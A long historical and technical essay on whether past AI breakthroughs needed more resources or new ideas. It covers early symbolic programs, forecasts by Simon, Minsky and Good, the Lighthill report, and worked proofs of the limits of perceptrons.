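# Scale or New Ideas: Past Predictions of Breakthroughs in Artificial Intelligence and What They Needed

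## What does it mean for a breakthrough to need a new idea?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Since the 1950s, its researchers have worked with several different methods, including programs that search through possible steps, programs that apply rules taken from specialists, and networks of simple units that learn from examples. More than once, quick early progress with one method led researchers or their backers to expect far more from it than it delivered. Funding and confidence fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, in periods now called AI winters. A method that stalled may have been sound and only needed more memory, rules, data or computing power, or it may have been one that could never have succeeded, in which case the field needed a new idea.

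Both diagnoses are old, and Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, gave both. In 1961 he wrote that methods which did well on easy problems had not carried over smoothly to hard ones, and that progress would take new ideas. In 1966 he wrote in *Scientific American* that programs were not more intelligent largely for lack of people, time and computer memory. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes both remarks in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). They do not quite contradict each other, because Minsky's group had spent the years between them working on what it believed were the new ideas. Still, deciding which diagnosis fits a given case takes some care about what the words mean.

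### Four terms

A paradigm is a shared method, with its typical problems and measures of success, that a research community develops for years. Two examples are symbolic AI, which builds systems from explicit symbols and rules that people write, and research on the perceptron, an early neural network that learns to classify by adjusting one layer of weights. The measures of success affect which paradigm seems to be winning. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* argues that symbolic AI looked stronger in the 1960s partly because its programs proved theorems easily, while perceptron researchers worked hard to get their systems to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. That comparison favours symbolic AI only if proving theorems matters more to intelligence than recognising patterns.

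Scaling means giving an unchanged method more of its main resource, which has differed from period to period. In heuristic search, where a program looks through possible sequences of steps and uses rules of thumb to select the promising ones, this resource was the number of steps. Builders of translation programs and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field) added rules and dictionary entries. Perceptrons could have more units. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, uses larger networks, more data and more computing power together. Minsky estimated in 1968 that great intelligence would need a million facts, when one of his showcase programs held a few hundred. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, made size part of their central hypothesis. As Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote it, any symbol system "of sufficient size" can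 be organised further to show general intelligence, though deciding how to organise it leaves a good deal of room for ideas.

A conceptual advance is a change in how a system represents information, searches or learns that lets it do something the earlier method could not have done with any feasible amount of resources. This definition excludes a trick that doubles a program's speed, as well as an original idea that only does what the old method would have done a year later on a bigger machine.

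General intelligence, often called AGI in machines, is the ability to handle about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Simon had something close to this in mind in 1957, when he forecast machines that could handle the full range of problems to which people have applied their minds. Because the definition concerns breadth, a machine that beats everyone at chess and does nothing else has no general intelligence. A case where scaling succeeded at one task is therefore little evidence about whether scaling is enough for general intelligence.

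### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it, thought that one mistake ran all through AI. In a talk to AI researchers that Dreyfus quotes, he complained that people who get a computer to do something for the first time treat the rest as an exercise in technical skill. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

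1. With a certain method, a program now does a little of what no program could do before.
2. What remains is more work of the same kind.
3. So continued work with this method will reach the goal.

The second premise is rarely argued for, though the conclusion depends on it. Bar-Hillel objected to it on the grounds that the step from nothing to a poor performance is much smaller than the step from a poor performance to a good one. Dreyfus thought this objection was too generous. He replied that nobody can claim even a first step towards a goal without some reason to think that more such steps would reach it, and these steps might lead away from it. He later compared the optimist to someone who makes steady progress up a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing to climb.

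More resources may still produce a breakthrough if Bar-Hillel's objection applies to it, though the amount needed would be painfully large, but no amount will be enough if Dreyfus's objection applies.

One of Dreyfus's examples is STUDENT, a program for algebra word problems that Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in the early 1960s. It cut sentences at cue words such as "times" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns, and tried to solve the resulting equations. If that failed, it cut the sentences differently and tried again. This worked because every proper input contained a solvable set of equations, so solving them confirmed that the program had cut in the right places. Ordinary conversation has no such check. Given a phrase about the number of times someone went to the movies, STUDENT read "times" as multiplication. Bobrow said that he had picked algebra because a restricted subject made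 things easier, but he still called the program a first step towards natural language communication with computers. The way the program works shows that the second premise fails here, because STUDENT relied on a feature of algebra problems that ordinary conversation lacks.

Bar-Hillel's own example was that playing chess well for six or seven moves does not show that a program can play the rest of the game. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes his use of this example at a conference in 1967. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had reported that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt played like a talented person with two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel publicly conceded that he seemed to be wrong. He later played the program himself at MIT. It gave standard replies within seconds until he deliberately made an unorthodox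 tenth move, when it computed for a minute and a half and blundered. The opening had tested its stock of standard replies but hardly its judgement. Thirty years later a computer beat the world champion, so Bar-Hillel's inference could be right without predicting how well computers would eventually play chess.

The charge of fallacy refutes only the claim that early success guarantees the goal. It leaves open how much early success counts as evidence. Suppose that any method capable of reaching the goal would certainly have produced the first demonstration. Seeing the demonstration then multiplies the odds in the method's favour by only 1.1 if nine in ten dead-end methods would also have produced it, but by ten if just one in ten would have. A demonstration is weak evidence if its builder chose the problems for their ease, and much stronger evidence if outsiders set the problems and the method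 keeps succeeding as they get harder.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of the opposite error, treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. Papert's complaint has some force in the case of the perceptron. Dreyfus called enthusiasm about its future a perfect example of fallacious thinking. That judgement holds up well for the one-layer machines of the 1960s, but today's deep networks descend from them. A judgement can be correct about one method and badly wrong about its whole family, so anyone making one should say exactly what they are holding fixed.

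### Holding the method fixed

Estimating what the remaining steps would require is more useful than asking whether the first step succeeded. One can measure how the unchanged method's results improve as it gets more of its main resource, then extend that trend to the goal. The next step is to compare the amount required with what anyone could have supplied by the date in question, and to check what actually reached the goal. If the old method would have reached it with the resources available, scale was enough, and a new idea that got there sooner was helpful but not necessary. If the old method needed more than anyone could supply, and a changed method succeeded, the goal needed a conceptual advance. If nothing has reached the goal yet, the question remains open.

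Suppose that a system's error falls in proportion to N<sup>−a</sup>, where N is the amount of the resource and a sets how steeply the error declines. To halve the error, N must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/a</sup>. That is about 1,000 times the resource at a = 0.1, but only about 10 times at a = 0.3. A new idea that raises a from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore makes an impractical improvement practical, though large improvements still require much more of the resource. Cutting the error to a tenth takes more than 2,000 times the resource at a = 0.3, compared with ten billion times at a = 0.1.

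An idea may also leave the slope unchanged and halve the error at every size. On the shallow slope, this has the same effect as using 1,000 times as much of the resource. If the amount people could afford doubled every two years, the idea would produce a result twenty years earlier than scaling alone would. Whether such an idea was "needed" depends on how long people were willing to wait.

Slopes this shallow occur in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) reports that the exponents Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models in 2020 were about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. At the first exponent, a model would have to be about 9,000 times larger to halve the part of the error that depends on model size. However, this is error in predicting text, and the exponents cannot be used to predict which tasks a model will manage once that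 error has fallen.

The test has weak points. Extending a trend assumes that the trend continues. This is the fallacy's second premise in numerical form, though several measured points support it better than one demonstration does, and new points can overturn it. Methods also usually change while people are measuring them. According to Forbes, Bar-Hillel concluded that it was Greenblatt who had been learning, because each time the chess program failed, he learned how to write a better one. Often nobody takes the measurement. One of the programs that Minsky promoted, Ross Quillian's model of word meaning, contained definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Dreyfus asked whether its data would grow linearly or exponentially as words were added, and found much hope but little information. Minsky himself expected such programs to bog down as their files grew.

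### Three kinds of limit

When progress levels off or costs rise sharply, the cause may be a limit on what a system can represent, what it can compute in the time available, or what it can learn from the available data.

The standard example of a limit on representation is a problem with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the answer should be yes when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron that works directly on the two inputs separates yes from no with a straight line, and no straight line gets more than three of the four cases right. More training therefore can't bring the error below a quarter. Even this kind of limit can sometimes be overcome with a large enough machine. Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite a later analysis of one-layer perceptrons on a larger problem, telling whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. The perceptrons could do it only with an absurdly large number of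 the fixed feature detectors whose outputs they weight.

Limits on computation come mostly from combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. With b options at each of d steps, there are b<sup>d</sup> possible sequences. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar take chess to have about 35 options at each of 80 steps, which gives roughly 10<sup>123</sup> sequences. Alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move, at best halves the exponent and leaves about 10<sup>61</sup> sequences, still far too many for a complete search. A computer 35 times faster can search only one step deeper without pruning, or two with the best possible pruning. Beating a human champion is much easier than searching completely, so how we judge a method depends heavily on the goal we choose.

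Data can run out too. Stone proved in 1982 that if a learner can assume only that the relation it is trying to learn is smooth, its mean squared error falls, in the worst case, no faster than m<sup>−2s/(2s+d)</sup>, where m is the number of examples, d the number of input variables and s a measure of smoothness. With s = 2, halving the error takes about 11 times as many examples when there are ten variables, and about 67 million times as many when there are a hundred. Yet networks learn to classify photographs, which have many thousands of pixels. The data must therefore have more structure than smoothness, and the error of a method that exploits this structure falls faster with more examples than the theorem allows for a method that doesn't.

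Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar call a paradigm structurally fragile when at least two of these limits bind at once on a given budget of data and computing power. They apply this criterion retrospectively, and some of the theorems they use date from the 1990s. They also say that theorems did not cause the AI winters, in which money, hardware and institutions also played a part. The criterion would also have been a doubtful forecasting tool. Finding the best weights for even a tiny network is still very hard in the worst case, and the classical guarantees about learning from limited data are nearly uninformative for modern deep networks, yet these networks learn well. A proof that a method cannot express the answer rules out that method, but a worst-case proof about computing or learning does not show how hard the cases that people care about will be.

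Bar-Hillel organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. Newell and Simon had programs proving theorems by 1956, and Frank Rosenblatt was training perceptrons before the decade ended. A discouraging report on machine translation appeared in 1966, followed by Minsky and Papert's critique of perceptrons in 1969 and a discouraging report on AI in general in 1973. The first AI winter followed. Expert systems brought funding back in the early 1980s. In 1986, backpropagation, a method for working out how each weight in a many-layered network should change, revived neural networks. The market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, deep networks became the main method for image recognition from 2012, and large language models followed from about 2018.

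## What did the first AI researchers predict, and why did their programs stop short?

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote one of the first working AI programs, the Logic Theorist, in 1955 and 1956. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell had wanted to begin with chess, but the computers he could use had too little memory for his design. The three chose logic instead, partly because Simon owned a copy of the book, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992).

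### How the two programs worked

On 9 August 1956 the Logic Theorist produced its first proof, of the theorem "if p implies not-p, then not-p". The proof starts from an axiom in Whitehead and Russell's book, "if A or A, then A". Putting not-p in place of A gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". They define "x implies y" as "not-x or y", so "not-p or not-p" is another way of writing "p implies not-p", and the theorem follows.

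These moves are easy to check but harder to find, because many axioms, earlier theorems and substitutions are available at every point. The Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to choose among them, such as preferring known theorems whose form resembled the target's. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was new, and History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* rates it as better than the original. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the program's builders wrote a paper on the proof with the program as a co-author, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it.

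Around 1960 the logician Hao Wang did much better on the same material. He recast the logic so that every rule, applied backwards, breaks a formula into simpler ones. His program proved more than 200 of the book's theorems in a few minutes of computing. The new representation removed nearly all of the search, which the Logic Theorist could only shorten, but it did not work beyond this kind of logic.

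Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a single program that could handle many subjects. They recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems, and noticed that these people often picked a step because it would remove some difference between what they had and what they wanted. The three built this method, called means-ends analysis, into the General Problem Solver, or GPS, from 1957. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) illustrates the method with the small problem of turning "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R".

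1. R is on the left and should be on the right. A rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" removes this difference and gives "(not-P implies Q) and R".
2. The part in brackets has "implies" where the target has "or". The definition of "implies" turns it into "P or Q".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping the two sides of the "or" gives "(Q or P) and R", which is the target.

Often the best step is not yet possible. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone in Pittsburgh who wants to be in Menlo Park, California. The largest difference is the distance, which a flight would remove, but the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket. GPS would treat each obstacle as a new problem and try to solve it in the same way. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied the program to eleven kinds of task, including puzzles, symbolic integration and parsing simple sentences.

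### The predictions

In November 1957, with the Logic Theorist working and GPS on the drawing board, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He and Newell had prepared the talk together, and it appeared as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
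- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

None of the predictions came true by 1967. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on computers vastly more powerful than those of 1957, as the blog Conversable Economist points out. An early candidate for the theorem dates from 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s. But the program did not discover the theorem, because people had already posed the question. The music prediction has no clear date, because Simon and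 Newell did not say which critics had to agree. By 1997 a program by the composer David Cope was imitating Bach well enough that an audience at the University of Oregon mistook its piece for one by Bach.

Most theories in psychology never took the predicted form. The prediction came true at most in the study of problem solving. Ohlsson (2012) writes in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that Newell and Simon's approach dominated that field for over three decades, until the early 1990s.

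Simon and Newell admitted in the talk that they had very few successful programs of this kind to support their predictions. Besides their own, they mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair game of checkers, and a computer in Illinois that composed music. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his complaint that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge.

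They said that computers could now begin on "ill-structured" problems, and gave three ways in which a problem can be ill-structured: its variables are words or symbols instead of numbers, its goal is vague, or nobody has a practical procedure for solving it. The Logic Theorist dealt with symbols and worked without an efficient procedure, but its goal was exact, since a proof either works or doesn't. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, one of their own examples, has no such test. So the program was evidence about two of the three difficulties, and the talk gave little reason to expect the same method to overcome vague goals.

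Other forecasts went further. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces this and many similar statements to their sources, including a series by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his best guess had moved sixteen years later, to about 1994, plus or minus ten years, for a machine far beyond any human intellect.

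In 1962, Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which nobody had yet done. He expected that a machine equal to a human baby would then need many times the expense, and one equal to a baby Newton only slightly more. His forecast relied on one initial breakthrough, followed by scaling that required only more money.

### Two quotations that need correcting

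The most startling forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor, but Darrach claimed it could travel about the moon for months.

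Minsky was not necessarily cautious in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range dates from 1981. Minsky's 1967 statement is much better evidence of what he expected, because he published it himself.

In his best-known prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, however, he expected people to keep jobs that required dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level machines.

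The context softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his technical claim, because his argument rested on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at. People can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them.

### Ten choices at every step

Faster computers could do little to help programs like these with the combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at every step, a computer that can search every twelve-step sequence in a day would need a million days to search every eighteen-step sequence. A computer a million times faster could therefore search only six steps further in a day. If speeds doubled every two years, such a computer would take about forty years to arrive.

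Memory runs out in the same way. The version of GPS that Newell described in 1963 had at most 16,000 words of working space and used 100 to 150 of them for each goal, so its fast memory could hold about 100 to 160 goals. With ten choices per step, that is barely enough to cover every possibility two steps deep, and a million times as much memory would cover eight steps.

Better selection helps far more. If a heuristic can safely discard seven of the ten choices at each step, the original computer gets through 25 steps in a day instead of twelve. A puzzle that Newell and Simon studied shows where such savings come from. The solver must replace each letter with a different digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. D + D is 10, so T must be 0, which leaves 40,320 ways. In the second column from the left,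 O plus E gives O, so E must be either 0, or 9 with a carry. Since T is already 0, E is 9. That leaves 5,040 ways, so these two inferences have removed nearly 99 per cent of the possibilities.

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon said that a task is a problem if solving it would take a large search without enough intelligence. Chess programs examined up to a million branches, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon conceded that selecting promising steps usually only slows the growth of the search, so the explosion is "only postponed". They also advised against relying on brute force in chess, which proved too pessimistic when that method later succeeded, although their 1957 prediction about chess had been too hopeful.

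### Why the heuristics did not transfer

The inferences in the DONALD puzzle depend on how people add in columns, and they don't help in proving a theorem. GPS was supposed to avoid this problem by keeping its general method separate from its knowledge of each subject, and in a sense it did. Its core took about 4,700 words of memory and dealt only with objects, operators and differences in the abstract. For each subject, a programmer had to add routines that detected differences, a ranking of those differences by importance, and a table of which operators reduced which difference. Only two subjects were complete in the 1963 version. Logic took another 2,100 words, and a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals took 900.

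The general part did little without these additions, which were useless outside their own subject. Even the general advice to reduce the difference between the current position and the goal can mislead. In the missionaries puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are missionaries. Halfway through the shortest solution, two people have to come back. By the obvious measure of progress, the number of people who have crossed, this increases the difference. A programmer who knows this can supply a better measure, but then the insight comes from the programmer.

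Newell and Simon found other weaknesses by comparing GPS with their recordings of people. Its subroutines ignored the wider situation and pursued one line deeper and deeper. People switched easily between a rough plan and its details, and many of their choices came from separate pieces of knowledge that applied only in certain situations. Newell and Simon began to write such knowledge as independent if-then rules, the form that builders of expert systems later adopted. Newell spent much of his later career looking for ways past the inflexibility of the early programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). Ohlsson is harsher, arguing that the search for general problem-solving strategies failed.

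Means-ends analysis carried over from logic to puzzles and then to robot planning, where STRIPS, the planning program written for the robot Shakey, used it. But the method was weak by itself, and people had to supply the knowledge that made it effective for each new kind of problem.

### SHRDLU and its blocks

Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, a graduate student at MIT, wrote a program called SHRDLU that seemed to avoid this weakness even with ordinary language. It worked in a simulated world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a table. A user could type an English instruction to find a block taller than the one the program was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU would work out what "it" referred to, plan the moves and carry them out. It could also explain, when asked, why it had moved something, by tracing the move back to the goal it served.

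Winograd got this performance by making grammar, meaning and planning work together. The instruction "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean putting the pyramid that is already on the block into the box, or putting the pyramid onto a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU could check each reading against its model of the scene and discard one that matched nothing there. This was an advance on programs that only matched keywords.

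Winograd's program worked because its model held every object in the blocks world and every relevant fact about it. The program could check each interpretation against that model, much as STUDENT could with algebra problems, but ordinary conversation seldom allows such a check. In Winograd's own example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. "They" means the councillors in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. To work this out, a program needs to know something about councils, protests and fear. There is no complete list of such facts, and adding more blocks to the program's world would not have supplied them.

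Even within the blocks world, SHRDLU was less robust than its published dialogue suggests. Winograd told an interviewer in 1991 that he had worked through that dialogue very carefully, line by line. The program would probably answer a question close to those in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it good enough to hand to someone else. He was under pressure to produce something he could demonstrate. By 1986, he had turned against the whole approach. In a book that year, he and Fernando Flores argued that a programmer must decide in advance which objects and properties matter, whereas people understand language against a background that nobody can fully spell out.

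### Lighthill and his critics

In Britain, the doubts reached the Science Research Council, which funded most university science. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge authority on fluid dynamics, for an outside opinion. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his opinion as that of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. He divided the field into advanced automation (A), the building of robots (B), and computer studies of the brain and nervous system (C). Work on robots was supposed to connect the other two.

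Lighthill thought that A and C were respectable, provided that researchers stayed close to the industrial or biological problem in hand, but that B had failed. Its general methods worked on toy problems and then ran into the combinatorial explosion. Some programs did better, but only because people had given them detailed knowledge of the particular problem. According to the *Lighthill report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Lighthill expected B to disappear within 25 years while A and C merged into neighbouring subjects. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

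The council published his survey with responses in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended category B as basic research with its own aims. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, argued that the field's main value lay in what it could teach about human thinking, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for this work. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy observed that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. His main complaint was that the three categories left out the field's central activity, studying problem solving apart from any application and from how brains do it. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

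He was right about that. Newell's chess design of 1955 already relied on rules of thumb because there were so many possible games. But knowing about the obstacle did not give researchers a way past it, and Newell and Simon's lecture two years later largely supports Lighthill on this point. Lighthill did worse as a forecaster. Research on robots and general problem solving was still going on 25 years later, by which time a computer had beaten the world chess champion.

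In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. He published the results the following year. About 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, about 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and about 42 per cent later than that. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. The largest group thus expected human-level machines only after 2022, much later than the dates that Good and the *Life* article had made familiar.

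In 1977 McCarthy said that further progress would need conceptual breakthroughs. He asked for 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take between five and 500 years.

### What later methods solved

Some of the breakthroughs came in search. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A*, a method that always continues from the most promising point found so far. It judges each point by adding the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining. If the estimate is never too high, the first solution A* reaches is the shortest. A* still needs a good estimate, and for a long time people had to devise one for each kind of problem.

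In the late 1990s, planning researchers found a way to compute estimates automatically. Their programs take a problem's description and solve an easier version in which no action undoes anything. In this version, a traveller who flies from Pittsburgh to California is also still in Pittsburgh. The length of the easy solution guides the search for a solution to the original problem. This removed much of the difficulty that had held GPS back, because the same program could now derive a different heuristic for each problem.

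Programs for logic improved in a similar way. From 1996, solvers for formulas made up of true-or-false variables began to learn from dead ends. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and records a constraint that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Engineers now use such solvers to check chip designs, on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. Faster computers helped too, but no feasible increase in speed would have let the older methods search the combinations of that many variables.

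All these methods still take exponential time in the worst case. They do well because practical problems have structure that a program can exploit, and they fail on problems without it. They also need an exact statement of the problem, including its objects, permitted steps and test for success. Newell and Simon said in 1975 that it was still an open question how a system could construct such a statement for itself, and better search did not resolve it.

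## Why did early neural networks stall, and what restarted them?

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, hoped to build a machine that could learn a task without an exact description of it. His perceptron would start with arbitrary connections and change them in response to examples.

### How a perceptron learns

The Mark I, which Rosenblatt's group built at the end of the 1950s, filled a room and had 400 light sensors in a square grid. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes how fixed wires ran from the sensors, largely at random, to 512 "association units". Each unit was connected to at most 40 sensors and switched on when their combined signal was strong enough. Adjustable connections, each a dial with its own small motor, then led to eight output units.

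Learning took place only in the adjustable connections. An output unit multiplies each incoming signal x by the weight w of its connection, adds the results, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold θ:

w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> ≥ θ

The learning rule changes nothing after a correct answer. If the unit stays off when it should be on, the rule raises the weight of every connection that carried a signal and lowers the threshold. If the unit is on when it should be off, the rule does the opposite. Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", meaning it should switch on when at least one input is on. Both weights start at 0, the threshold starts at 1, and each correction changes each affected value by 1.

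1. The input (0, 1) gives a total of 0, so the unit wrongly stays off. The weight on input two rises to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.
2. The input (0, 0) gives a total of 0, which now reaches the threshold. The unit is wrongly on, so the threshold goes back up to 1.
3. The input (1, 0) gives 0, and the unit wrongly stays off. The weight on input one rises to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.
4. The input (0, 0) again switches the unit on, and the threshold returns to 1.

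Both weights and the threshold are now 1, and the unit answers all four possible inputs correctly.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 guarantees that if some setting of the weights is right for every example, the perceptron learning rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky told an interviewer that he did not believe this at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

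Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give a short proof that Albert Novikoff published in 1962. The threshold counts as one more weight, and the weights together form an arrow that starts with length zero. R is the length of the longest input, and the margin γ is the smallest distance between any example and a boundary that separates the examples correctly. Each correction moves the arrow at least γ in the direction of the correct solution, so T corrections move it at least Tγ. A correction happens only when the arrow points the wrong way for the current example, so it adds at most R<sup>2</sup> to the square of the arrow's length. After T corrections, the arrow is at most R√T long. It cannot extend further in any direction than its own length, so Tγ ≤ R√T, which means T is at most (R/γ)<sup>2</sup>.

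With R = 10, the rule makes at most 100 corrections if the margin is 1, and at most a million if the margin is 0.01. The theorem applies only to the training examples, not to new ones. If no suitable weights exist, the rule never stops making corrections.

### What Rosenblatt promised in 1958

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. The Mark I perceptron had not been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704, a two-million-dollar computer at the Weather Bureau. In one experiment, the program correctly identified whether a randomly placed square was on the left or right of its field of view in 97 of 100 trials.

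The most notorious forecast from that day appeared in the *New York Times*, which reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to another article in the same newspaper, Rosenblatt himself predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands were within reach. A perceptron that could hear speech in one language and instantly translate it into another was only one more step away, though he called that step difficult.

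Rosenblatt complained afterwards that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and he mentioned an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. But he exaggerated too. In a 1959 paper, he called the perceptron a machine "capable of having original ideas".

Telling left from right was also an unusually easy test. A simple perceptron treats two figures as similar if they cover many of the same sensors, whatever their shapes. Olazaran points out that the program could not have told squares from triangles if they had been about the same size and scattered over both sides. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limit in his 1962 book, where he also listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train connections in the earlier layers. Machines have since done everything he forecast to the *Times*, but the "one more step" took decades and required a different kind of network.

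### Exclusive-or, by proof and by construction

Exclusive-or is the two-input problem in which the answer should be yes when exactly one input is on. The reason that a single unit cannot solve it takes only four inequalities. The weights and the threshold would have to satisfy all of these:

- Both inputs are off and the unit stays off: 0 < θ
- Only input one is on and the unit switches on: w<sub>1</sub> ≥ θ
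- Only input two is on and the unit switches on: w<sub>2</sub> ≥ θ
- Both inputs are on and the unit stays off: w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> < θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> must be larger than θ, which contradicts the last condition. So no suitable weights exist.

A person can easily get round this by adding two "hidden" units between the inputs and the output and setting the weights and thresholds by hand. Both inputs connect to both hidden units with weights of 1. One hidden unit has a threshold of 0.5 and computes "or", and the other has a threshold of 1.5 and computes "and". The output unit has a weight of 1 from the "or" unit, a weight of −1 from the "and" unit, and a threshold of 0.5.

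| Inputs | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The limits of single-layer networks were already known when Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate them and noted that networks with intermediate layers can compute any function of this kind. The problem, he wrote, was that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

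### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert's main results are much stronger. They studied perceptrons with one layer of association units, each of which could compute any fixed function of the image points connected to it. By this definition, the network in the table is a perceptron if its hidden units are set in advance. Minsky and Papert instead limited the number of image points that each association unit receives. They called the largest such number in a perceptron its order.

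Minsky and Papert's first example was parity, which is whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. With two points, this is exclusive-or, which the units in the table solve by receiving both points. Minsky and Papert proved that with n points, at least one unit must receive all n.

The proof averages a working perceptron's weights over every possible shuffle of the image's points. Shuffling does not change parity, so the result is another working perceptron, whose total depends only on t, the number of lit points. If each unit takes input from at most k points, this total is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. It must be below the threshold when t is 0, above it when t is 1, below it again when t is 2, and so on up to n, the number of points in the image. The polynomial therefore crosses the threshold n times. Since a polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k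 times, k must be at least n.

On the Mark I's grid, one unit would have needed connections to all 400 sensors, but each unit could have at most 40. Adding more units with that limit would not have helped, no matter how many.

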